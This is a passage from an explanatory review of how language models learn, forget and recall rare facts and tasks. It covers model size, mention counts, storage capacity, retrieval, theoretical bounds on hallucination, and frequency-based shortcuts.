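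A network with a fourth slot can then learn the rare task undisturbed. A network with only three slots has to give up part of a common feature to learn part of a rare one. If a training step turns the third slot through an angle θ towards the rare feature, the loss changes by

(2.4 − 2.0) × sin²θ

This is an increase for even a slight turn. The residual reappears, the common task's gradient returns, and the next steps undo the change.

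In the full mixture of tasks, the theory gives a threshold for the residual. Networks learned almost nothing of the rarest task until the residual was below this threshold, and then learned it well. The team found the same pattern with four distributions of task frequencies.

In narrow networks, learning a rare task becomes what the team calls an update-and-forget loop. The simplest example has one slot and two tasks with one feature each. A rare example turns the slot by a small angle θ₀ towards the rare feature. Each common example then turns it part of the way back, so that after G of them the remaining angle is

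θ ≈ (1 − 2η)^G × θ₀

where η is the step size. If η is 0.01, half of the progress has gone after about 34 steps, and after 1,000 steps only about two billionths remain. A rare example that arrives then has practically nothing to build on.

### The same number of examples, further apart

If a model fails to learn rare examples because later training steps overwrite what it learned from them, longer gaps between those examples should affect learning even when their total number stays the same. To test this, the team withheld the rarest task for a fixed number of steps, put all the withheld examples into one batch, and repeated the cycle. Each of these batches contained about 20 rare examples when the gap was 64 steps and about 390 when it was 1,280 steps.

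With longer gaps between batches of rare examples, every network retained less of the rare task at the end of training. The effect was much stronger in narrow networks, which lost nearly all of what they learned from each batch before the next one, than in wide networks, which retained enough for learning to accumulate across batches.

Part of this effect may have another cause. The team used a version of Adam and capped the size of the gradient, and both limit how much a network can learn from a single batch. Twenty batches with 20 rare examples each might therefore teach a network more than one batch with 390, even if the network forgot nothing between batches. But these limits would not explain the decline in performance on the task that the team directly measured after each batch.

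Chang, Park and colleagues had already observed the same rise and fall with arbitrary facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed the pre-training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, ten times, 100 steps apart. The correct answers became more probable straight after each insertion, then less probable as ordinary training continued. The immediate gain was larger in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one, but no larger late in pre-training than early on.

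Chang and colleagues infer a *learnability threshold* beyond which the gap between two mentions of a fact is longer than the gain from the first takes to disappear, so the gains never add up, however long training lasts. They estimated this threshold by extrapolation and expect it to vary between kinds of facts. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 puts 16 times as many training steps between mentions, and it made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter, measured in tokens of text.

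In OLMo, the share of the gain that remained fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. This differs from the one-slot example, where a fixed number of steps always removes the same proportion of what is left.

### Rare tasks in language models

*Why Larger Models Learn More* then reports experiments on OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, or about 50,000 batches. Because natural tasks are hard to count, the experiments add examples of two invented tasks to the training text.

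They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. The models never saw these numbers. An example consists of two of the tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer is one of two arbitrary words, depending on whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. One example reads "resort zebrafish pony", where "pony" means true. In the addition task, the answer is the token whose number is the sum of the other two tokens' numbers, less 100 if the sum is 100 or more. They trained the models on half of each task's 10,000 possible examples and tested them on the other half, so memorising the training examples was not enough to pass.

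The task's frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches, which is about 1 token in 40 million. At the lowest frequency, a full run contains only about 5,000 examples.

Larger models learned the comparison task at frequencies where smaller ones failed. When the task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models with equal loss on ordinary text also had about equal loss on the task, whatever their size. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at a different level, while the larger ones kept learning. Models with the same loss on ordinary text could therefore differ in whether they knew the task. The larger models also did better at this frequency when trained with the same amount of computing as the smaller ones.

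Addition was harder. Only the larger models learned to answer unseen sums, and only when the task was fairly frequent.

Here too, the models' loss on the task was higher when the examples came at longer intervals, even though their overall frequency was the same. The team inserted one comparison example in every batch, or 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth.

The models that succeeded at comparison had learned the hidden order of the tokens. The team found a single direction in one model's internal activity that encoded a token's place in the order. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another example, the model's answer changed accordingly in 96% of cases.

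### Measuring the interference

To see whether ordinary text was disturbing the rare task, the team inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the task, they calculated the direction in which all 10,000 comparison examples together would move the parameters, then measured how closely each batch's gradient matched it. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

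In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient from batches containing the comparison task had an average similarity of 0.08 to the task. The part of the gradient from other text was almost exactly at right angles to the task, with an average similarity of 0.00008 and a spread of 0.02, so ordinary training hardly affected what the model had learned about the task.

In the 20-million-parameter model, the part from other text had an average similarity of 0.10 and a spread of 0.09. The team attributes these values to chance collisions, which drown out the signal from the task, because they varied so widely from batch to batch. The positive average suggests, if anything, that the other text was helping. Chance collisions are more likely in a small model because two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√d in size, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions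 and 0.01 for 10,000.

These measurements cover one task and one layer in three models, so they are weaker evidence than the differences in what the models learned. The team also thinks interference only partly explains why larger models do better, since larger models can also represent more complicated functions and may learn more from each example.

The team did not test models with more than 4 billion parameters, or small models trained on far more text than usual. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so tasks that are much rarer might behave differently. They varied only frequency in the language models, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

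The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another explanation, from a team at MIT, based on *superposition*, in which networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. The regression problem has no superposition, since each slot holds one feature's worth of information. The width of a real language model therefore doesn't equal the number of features it can learn.

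### Size moves the edge of the tail

In the regression problem, each extra slot goes to the next feature in the ranking, so a wider network learns rarer features. If every task has one feature of equal strength and frequencies fall as 1/k², a network twice as wide can learn tasks that are a quarter as common. But if there are infinitely many tasks, some are always left out. These make up about 6% of the examples at a width of 10 and about 0.6% at a width of 100.

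Ordinary text shows a similar pattern. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level at first, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off again. Most drops came early, followed by a long tail of later ones. The distribution kept this shape whether the team increased training steps, data or model size. Some tokens remained unlearned, though not necessarily because the model lacked a fact.

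### From single examples to a rule

Retention matters for learning rules as well as arbitrary facts. No single example reveals the hidden order of 100 tokens, so a model has to keep some trace of many examples until a pattern emerges. At first, these traces may be little more than memories of particular examples.

In the addition task, some of the larger models showed *grokking*, in which a model first fits its training examples and only much later starts answering new ones correctly. Smaller models never reached that point. The team concludes that memorising can be a step towards learning a general rule, which fits Vitaly Feldman's theory that doing well on rare cases can require memorising them.

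The evidence for this is indirect, because the team did not stop a model from memorising and then check whether it still learned the rule. The closest test varied the gaps, and models that had longer to forget the examples did worse on the task.

### Alternatives to a larger model

Since utility depends on frequency, developers can also help a model learn a rare task by adding more examples of it. The team suggests this may be more efficient than training a larger model. But developers need to know in advance which rare tasks they want the model to learn.

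They can also change the *optimiser*, the method that turns gradients into parameter changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With every optimiser they tried, the model learned the most common people almost perfectly. For rare people, Adam did better than plain gradient descent with momentum, and the newer Muon did better still. Muon splits the gradient for each table of parameters into independent directions and makes them all equally strong, so the directions that correspond to frequent facts no longer dominate the parameter changes. How well a model learns rare facts therefore depends on its training method as well as its size.

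*Replay* protects knowledge during later training by penalising changes in the model's predictions on earlier kinds of text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did, even when the model itself generated the text used for replay. But replay could not make up for a lack of capacity. A 6-million-parameter model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a similar model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had enough capacity for both. Replay with generated text may also protect rare facts less, since a model is unlikely to mention facts it barely knows.

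Adding examples does not always work either. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested whether it preferred "she" to "he" after openings such as "Sue cried because". It was right 94% of the time by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, even though the training text still contained evidence for the rule. A general preference for "he", which is more common in the text, had displaced the rule. The smaller models in the public Pythia family also learned the rule and then lost it. The decline was deepest in the smallest model and did not occur in models with 410 million parameters or more.

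Li and Sreedhar then trained the small model on web text with added sentences that supported the rule. They used up to three times the density at which the rule survives in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, but the model still failed the tests. Concentrating the extra sentences in the period before the collapse didn't help either. The added sentences used different names from the tests, so the model could pass only by applying the rule to new names.

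This was one rule in one very small model, and a common pattern contradicted it. The invented comparison task had no conflicting pattern, which may be why more examples helped there.

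## How accuracy depends on the number of mentions

Most of the experiments on storage and overwriting used invented facts, because researchers can control how often those appear. Measuring how exposure affects knowledge of the real world requires counting mentions in real training data. Kandpal and colleagues were among the first to do this on a large scale. They ran *entity-linking* software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections. For each question in two large sets of factual questions, they then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

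BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. On questions with more than 100,000 documents, this model was over four times as accurate as a smaller BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

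Rare questions might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human answers to the same kind of question and found the opposite pattern, with people doing best on the questions that had the fewest documents. (The people had the relevant text in front of them, so this shows that the rare questions were easy to understand, which is different from being easy to remember.)

To test causation directly, they also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. A second model, trained on the remaining text, did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. On rare questions there was little difference,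 because the first model had answered few of them correctly. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on common facts depends on how often they are mentioned, but little evidence about what the fifth or tenth mention of a rare fact contributes.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated the measurement with a stricter count. They used nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose 97 million documents anyone can search. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best keyword matches, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model check whether each passage actually answered the question. They sorted the questions into four groups by number of confirmed documents: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and 51 or more. In models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the rarest group to the most common. When the search found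 no supporting document, the 1.9-billion-parameter model they tested was right only about 1% of the time.

The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such trend. Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest that these models lack the capacity to memorise facts. But they answered fewer than 3% of questions from one of the two test sets even when given the answer, so they may have been unable to answer questions at all.

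### Which facts a larger model adds

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare questions. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost exactly in a straight line with the logarithm of its size. If that line continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, or a strong system trained specially for the task. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵.) The larger figure is nearly six million times the size of the largest model they measured, so the estimate is better evidence of how slowly BLOOM improved than of what a future model will need.

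Collecting more text didn't look promising either. The five collections came from different sources, but how common a fact was in one largely matched how common it was in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were even more pessimistic about the value of making models larger. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people discuss each subject on the web. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. Even the low scores may overstate what the models know, since a person's name is often enough to guess their nationality.

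Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found nearly the reverse. They trained small models (around 200 million parameters) and medium ones (around 400 million) with four architectures on Wikipedia, and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact. On facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, the small models scored 79 to 89% on a multiple-choice test and the medium ones 81 to 88%, so size made no consistent difference. On rarer facts, every medium model beat the small model with the same architecture, but only by two to four points.

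They also fitted a curve to the chance that a model answers correctly after *x* mentions:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α, which measures how efficiently a model learns from repetition, ranged from 0.084 for the weakest model to 0.120 for the best. Once a fact has more than a few mentions, each tenfold increase in mentions removes about 18% of the remaining errors for the weakest model and 24% for the best. BLOOM's rise from 25% to 55% is equivalent to about 16% per tenfold increase, though the tests and counting methods differ. The curve fits the data only roughly and underestimates the models' accuracy on the most common facts.

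The two findings about size are compatible if a larger model uses its extra capacity for the facts just beyond a smaller model's cut-off, as the knapsack account predicts. The common facts in Christoph and colleagues' study would be well within the small models' cut-off, and most of PopQA's least popular questions would be beyond even GPT-3's.

The best support for this comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Li tested 201 models, including leading commercial models of mid-2026, on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In some questions, Li asked when a university or a bridge opened. In others, Li named a computer scientist and asked for the person's field and one piece of related evidence, such as a paper. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest.

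Part of that pattern is built into the test. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, so a question is in the fourth tier because a model with 32 billion parameters missed it and one with 235 billion got it right. The tiers roughly follow fame, although they are not counts of mentions. The median computer scientist had 6,859 citations in the third tier and 325 in the seventh.

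OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions in the sixth tier correctly, up from 44% for GPT-5. In the seventh, the best models scored 22 to 28%, and Li suspects that some of those answers were lucky guesses. Scores for more cautious models are harder to interpret, because Li counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, so its low score may be due more to reluctance to answer than to lack of knowledge.

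Better training methods don't seem to have reduced how large a model must be to get these facts right. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models got hardly any more of them right than older models of the same size. Over roughly the same period, scores on a test of difficult science questions rose by about two points a month for models of a given size.

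### Bits per parameter

Controlled experiments can measure how much information a model stores after a given number of exposures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person's details, not counting the name, took 47.6 bits to specify. They used a model's loss on the names and details alone to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

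The models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, whatever their depth or width, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the details of roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures to each person's details, but only about 2 million after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

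Those figures come from models trained only on biographies. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, a model stored one twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as it did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures with the junk, it stored slightly less than after 100 without it. A model therefore learns much less from a given number of mentions when it also has to fit other text with the same parameters, as in the experiments that mixed biographies into web pages.

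Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 simply by putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage. They compare the marker to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. The model learned which marker signalled useful text without explicit instruction.

### Famous subjects, obscure facts

Wikipedia views and citations measure how often people discuss a subject, but most mentions don't include any given fact about it. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but few will give its opening date. A model may therefore have seen a fact about a subject far less often than the number of mentions suggests.

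Li's results show how the gap grows with a subject's prominence. The table measures prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject, and gives the average share of models that answered correctly.

| Language editions covering the subject | Questions about names | Questions about founding years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

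The last row covers only 39 cases, so the apparent drop in knowledge of years may be due to chance. The kind of subject also matters. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 points more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Li's explanation is that bibliographies are full of journal names and dates, whereas a town's founding date tends to appear in one section of one article.

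Models can also recognise some people much better than others with similar reputations. Citations and a related measure of influence explained only about 35% of the variation in which computer scientists the models recognised. The models recognised researchers whose names were attached to widely used software much better than their citations suggested. They recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as well as those with distinctive names, perhaps partly because many mentions of the common names refer to other people.

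Kandpal and colleagues' method avoids some of this by counting only documents in which the subject and the answer appear together. Counts of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, still predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found a similar difference in medical vocabulary. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on 800 pairs of terms and catalogue numbers, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. The model learned a pair faster if the number was common in the medical literature, but the frequency of the term made no detectable difference. Doctors write about ataxia all the time without giving its catalogue number. (This experiment measured how fast the model learned during extra training,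 so it is only indirect evidence about what pre-training had taught it.)

Seeing two things mentioned together isn't enough for a model to learn how they are related. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained further on invented facts stated in ordinary narrative text. The models learned that the two names in each fact went together, but gave the answer nearly the same probability whether the sentence stated the fact or denied it.

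Rarity also takes different forms. Badhe and colleagues divide the long tail into four overlapping kinds:

- In less common languages, there is less text to learn from, and software designed around English chops words into many small fragments, which makes them harder to learn.
- Cultural knowledge is uneven. Models rank American holidays accurately by popularity but do much worse with those of sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia.
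- Specialist knowledge includes rare diseases, local law and old crafts. In one medical test, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's signs and symptoms.
- Knowledge can be rare because of its date, either because it is newer than the training data or because it concerns a past that few people have written about online.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, within each language it covers, models recall frequently mentioned facts more reliably than rarely mentioned ones and learn many of the frequent ones early in training.

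### Why varied wording helps

A fact repeated in the same words is less useful to a model than one that appears in several forms. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one fixed text for each. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Under the same training settings, giving each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order raised accuracy to 96.6%.

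To find out why, they looked at the model's internal activity just after it had read a person's name. If the model had connected the name with an employer, a simple classifier should have been able to identify the employer from that activity. With one biography per person, the classifier succeeded about 2% of the time. The information became available only just before the employer's name was due, once the model had read the birth date, the university and the other details before it. The model had learned to continue a particular passage, and a question that contained only the name included too little of that passage for it to produce the employer. With five reordered biographies per person, the classifier succeeded almost every time, because no fixed sequence of details preceded the employer and the name was the only dependable clue.

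When some of the invented people had many varied biographies, the model also correctly answered more questions about people who had only one. It had apparently learned a way of storing facts that worked for both groups.

Rewording the same facts doesn't use extra capacity, either. In the 2024 experiments, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when the 1,000 exposures were identical, and slightly more when the wording varied. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend that developers use a small model to rephrase rare but important material before pre-training. But rephrasing doesn't always work, since the models that couldn't tell a fact from its denial had trained on ten paraphrases of each fact.

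Another reason to treat counts of mentions with caution is that a model probably learns less from five copies of the same press release than from five articles by different people. A rare fact is more likely to exist in only one wording. A low score may also partly reflect facts that a model has stored but can't recall.

### Supplying the document

With *retrieval*, a model can read a fact instead of having to remember it, because a search system finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues first tested the ideal case, in which the model always received a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions, and models now did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, reversing the usual trend. People had shown the same pattern. Kandpal and colleagues think this is probably because rare questions tend to be simpler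 once the text is available.

When an ordinary keyword search supplied three paragraphs, models still did better at every level of frequency, and again improved most on questions about rare facts. But the search was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts, so it made accuracy depend partly on frequency. Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA.

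In the NanoKnow experiments, giving the larger models a passage from the training data roughly doubled their accuracy on questions people typed into Google, from 22–28% to 48–53%. Accuracy still rose with the number of training documents, though less steeply than without the passage. This conflicts with Kandpal and colleagues' ideal case, where the trend reversed. The difference may be due to the passages. Gu, Jedidi and Lin supplied about 200 words from a web page, centred on the answer, which may have been less helpful than a well-chosen paragraph from Wikipedia.

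They also compared questions answerable from the training data with questions for which they had found no support in it. For every question, they gave the model a passage written to contain the answer, and another language model marked the response. The larger models scored four to six points higher on the questions with support. Training on a fact seems to help a model use a document that states it, although the unsupported questions may also have been harder.

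Irrelevant text does more damage than that. Given only the right passage, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models answered 49% of the Google questions. Putting one irrelevant passage between the right passage and the question cut this to 45%, and putting four there cut it to 38%. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval can even make a large model worse on popular subjects, because a misleading passage can displace a correct answer the model would otherwise have given. In their tests, searching only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

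## What models do with facts seen once or never

A search system can't always supply the right document, so models often have to answer without it. When asked for a fact it never learned, a model still outputs a probability for every possible next token. For a stranger's birthday, it might spread that probability fairly evenly over 365 dates. Whichever date it picks will look like an answer, but it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a *hallucination*.

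Models are less accurate on facts that their training data mentions less often. For arbitrary facts, a simple count of that data also gives a minimum rate at which a certain kind of model must make things up.

### Estimating what the data leaves out

Suppose a small collection of text contains ten statements of people's birthdays: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about a dentist, a plumber and a librarian. How likely is the next birthday statement from the same source to be about somebody new?

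The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, is the share of observations that are *singletons*, meaning things that appear exactly once. Here three of the ten statements are singletons, so the estimate is 30%. (The share is of statements. Three of the five people are singletons, but that 60% is not the estimate.)

To see why this works, we can remove each statement in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for Einstein and Curie but not for the dentist, the plumber or the librarian, so three of the ten statements would have been new to someone who had read only the other nine. The estimate works for any distribution of frequencies, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n observations.

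### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive a lower limit on hallucination. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. *Miscalibration* measures how far a model's probabilities are from real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up in real text, on average, at that same rate.

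Kalai and Vempala illustrate the bound with posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of all such posts state something that appears only once, then about half of future posts will state something new. At least roughly half of a calibrated model's output must therefore describe lunches it has never read about. Nothing in the data shows which of these possible lunches happened, and the vast majority did not, so nearly all of that output is false.

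The proof assumes that the training text contains only true statements, with at most one arbitrary fact per document, and that the world doesn't change. It also assumes *regularity*, which means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Most of these conditions make the task easier than it is in practice, where mistakes in the training text would add to the error. The result holds for any network design, because the proof makes no assumptions about it.

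The bound doesn't cover systematic facts or facts that appear many times. Titles of books and articles should be in the second group, since authors and publishers list them in many places, yet early chatbots were notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as one possible cause, which would fit the storage thresholds in trained models. A small enough network may fail to learn a fact that appears a hundred times, so the singleton share can greatly understate the problem.

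### The bound for birthdays

Oddly, the 2023 bound is almost useless for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and a singleton share of 20% would leave nothing. Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version in 2025 that also covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid response. They define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Then, again with a probability of at least 99%,

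error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is the miscalibration. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and there are a billion training examples. With E = 364, the second term is 0.5 percentage points, and the third is another 0.5. A calibrated model must then give false birthdays at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples the third term grows to 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker.

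The same theorem shows that a calibrated learner can get its error rate on arbitrary facts down to about the singleton rate.

The argument depends on δ. To calculate it, take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold, about 1 in 364 for birthdays. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives these answers and their actual share of the training distribution. If the gap isn't zero, scaling all those probabilities up or down together could lower the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment will usually have made it by the end of pre-training. Calibration and the errors that come with it are therefore by-products of reducing the loss. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

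### Testing the prediction

Nobody can count the singletons in a commercial model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built data in which they controlled the count. They first used a very simple language model, which picks each item based only on the one before. They trained many such models, each on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows a false share below 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

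They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on biographies of invented people. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements.

Miao and Kearns also made calibration worse on purpose, by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each late in the training of the smallest T5 model. Hallucination in freely written biographies fell by about 40%. When they prompted the model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slightly. They attribute the drop in hallucination to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated people and writing about uncertain ones less often. The model had shifted its output towards facts it already knew without learning more, which doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else.

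The benefit of repetition also depends on its timing. In the GPT-2 models, early repetition cut hallucination by 8 to 10%, while late repetition increased it. Repeating at both stages helped none of the four models.

### Can a model avoid error by giving up calibration?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions even a very miscalibrated model is almost certain to hallucinate sometimes, unless it only repeats its training data. Miao and Kearns's result therefore doesn't mean that enough miscalibration could stop hallucination altogether. Das and Srivastava say that a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones, the chance is at least 1 − K/U that a model that innovates also gives some probability to a falsehood.

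They also bound how much of the output is false. If there are at most a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, and 10% of the model's output consists of unseen statements, then with 99% confidence at least 9% of its output is false. The model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, but it has no way of picking out the true ones.

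Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training data, so more text helps only if unseen statements then make up a smaller share of the model's output. By contrast, one version of the 2023 bound weakens as the data grows without an extra assumption about probabilities, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination.

Their experiment is less convincing than the proof because it measured garbled reviews, which are very different from false facts such as a wrong birthday. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of generated texts that judges didn't accept as reviews closely followed the share that were new.

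All these proofs assume regularity, which is plainly false for many subjects. A chemist can tell that some untested compounds are more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that if every unseen statement were equally likely to be true, models could hardly discover anything. They add a category of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each of these has an even chance of being true, a model that generates statements from this category can expect to produce as many discoveries as falsehoods.

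They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. The correct answers came from data newer than the models' knowledge. Models whose training sets contained more singletons made more correct proposals. So the tendency to go beyond the data, which leads models to invent birthdays, can be useful where there are regularities to exploit, though birthdays have none.

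### Why a single example can be worth memorising

Feldman (2019) proves in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner does worse on long-tailed data if it ignores facts it has seen only once and concentrates on patterns, even though a single mention is weak evidence.

A collection of 50,000 labelled photographs might include just one of a certain bird in flight. If pictures like this make up about 1 in 50,000 of all photographs, more will turn up, and a learner that has memorised the label will get them right. If they make up 1 in 50 million, memorising the label is practically useless. The learner can't tell from a single photograph which is the case. In long-tailed data, enough of the examples that appear only once are worth memorising that the best policy is to memorise them all.

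Feldman defines memorisation as the probability that a model trained on an example labels it correctly, minus the probability that it does so when trained without that example. He calculates that with 50,000 kinds of example, frequencies that follow Zipf's law and a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the sample will be singletons. A learner that doesn't fit them will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten possible labels.

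The theory assumes unlimited storage, but real networks have limited capacity. When a network has no room for examples it saw only once, or overwrites them, it loses accuracy on new data as well as on those examples. Feldman notes that this is why compressing a model can hurt rare groups disproportionately.

If the only photograph of the bird has the wrong label, the learner usually can't detect the error, and it should memorise that label too as long as it is the likeliest one. The equivalent for a language model would be to accept an obscure claim it has seen only once, which is sensible on average but occasionally leads to a false belief.

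### When fame stands in for size

Instead of guessing at random, a model can fill a gap with a clue that is easy to learn and often right. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but OLMo 2's training data mentions France 211 million times and Brazil only 67 million. Across all countries, the number of mentions correlates fairly well with area (0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model that knows no areas can therefore beat chance by naming the country mentioned more often in its training data.

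To find out when models do this, Chan and colleagues tried to predict each model's answers throughout training. They used three clues: which country the data had mentioned more often so far, which the question named first, and which was really larger. They then removed one clue at a time and measured how much worse their predictions became.

They trained small models, of 163 million parameters, on ordinary text plus some sentences that stated correct comparisons. The models went through up to three phases:

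- At first, they favoured the country with more mentions. This tendency peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by step 1,000.
- Next, they favoured a position in the question, such as always naming the first country.
- Only then did they begin to choose by actual size, and only if there were enough comparison sentences. When these made up 0.1% of the data, the models got there. At 0.01% they never did, and they stayed stuck on position.

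When the team selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the first phase became much weaker and the models learned the real comparison sooner. This is good evidence that the long tail itself encourages the shortcut, although the selection also changed the text's subject matter.

The OLMo 2 models went through the same phases in the same order, with no added sentences. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion model learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion.

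A model in the first phase that names France as larger than Brazil may only be picking the name that is mentioned more often. The team also asked which of two things was smaller, or lower on some other scale. The more famous name is usually the wrong answer to these questions, but the number of mentions was still the best predictor for eight of the nine at the earliest available checkpoint of the largest model. If a model names France as both the larger country and the smaller one, it has no consistent belief about the two countries' sizes and just tends to name France.

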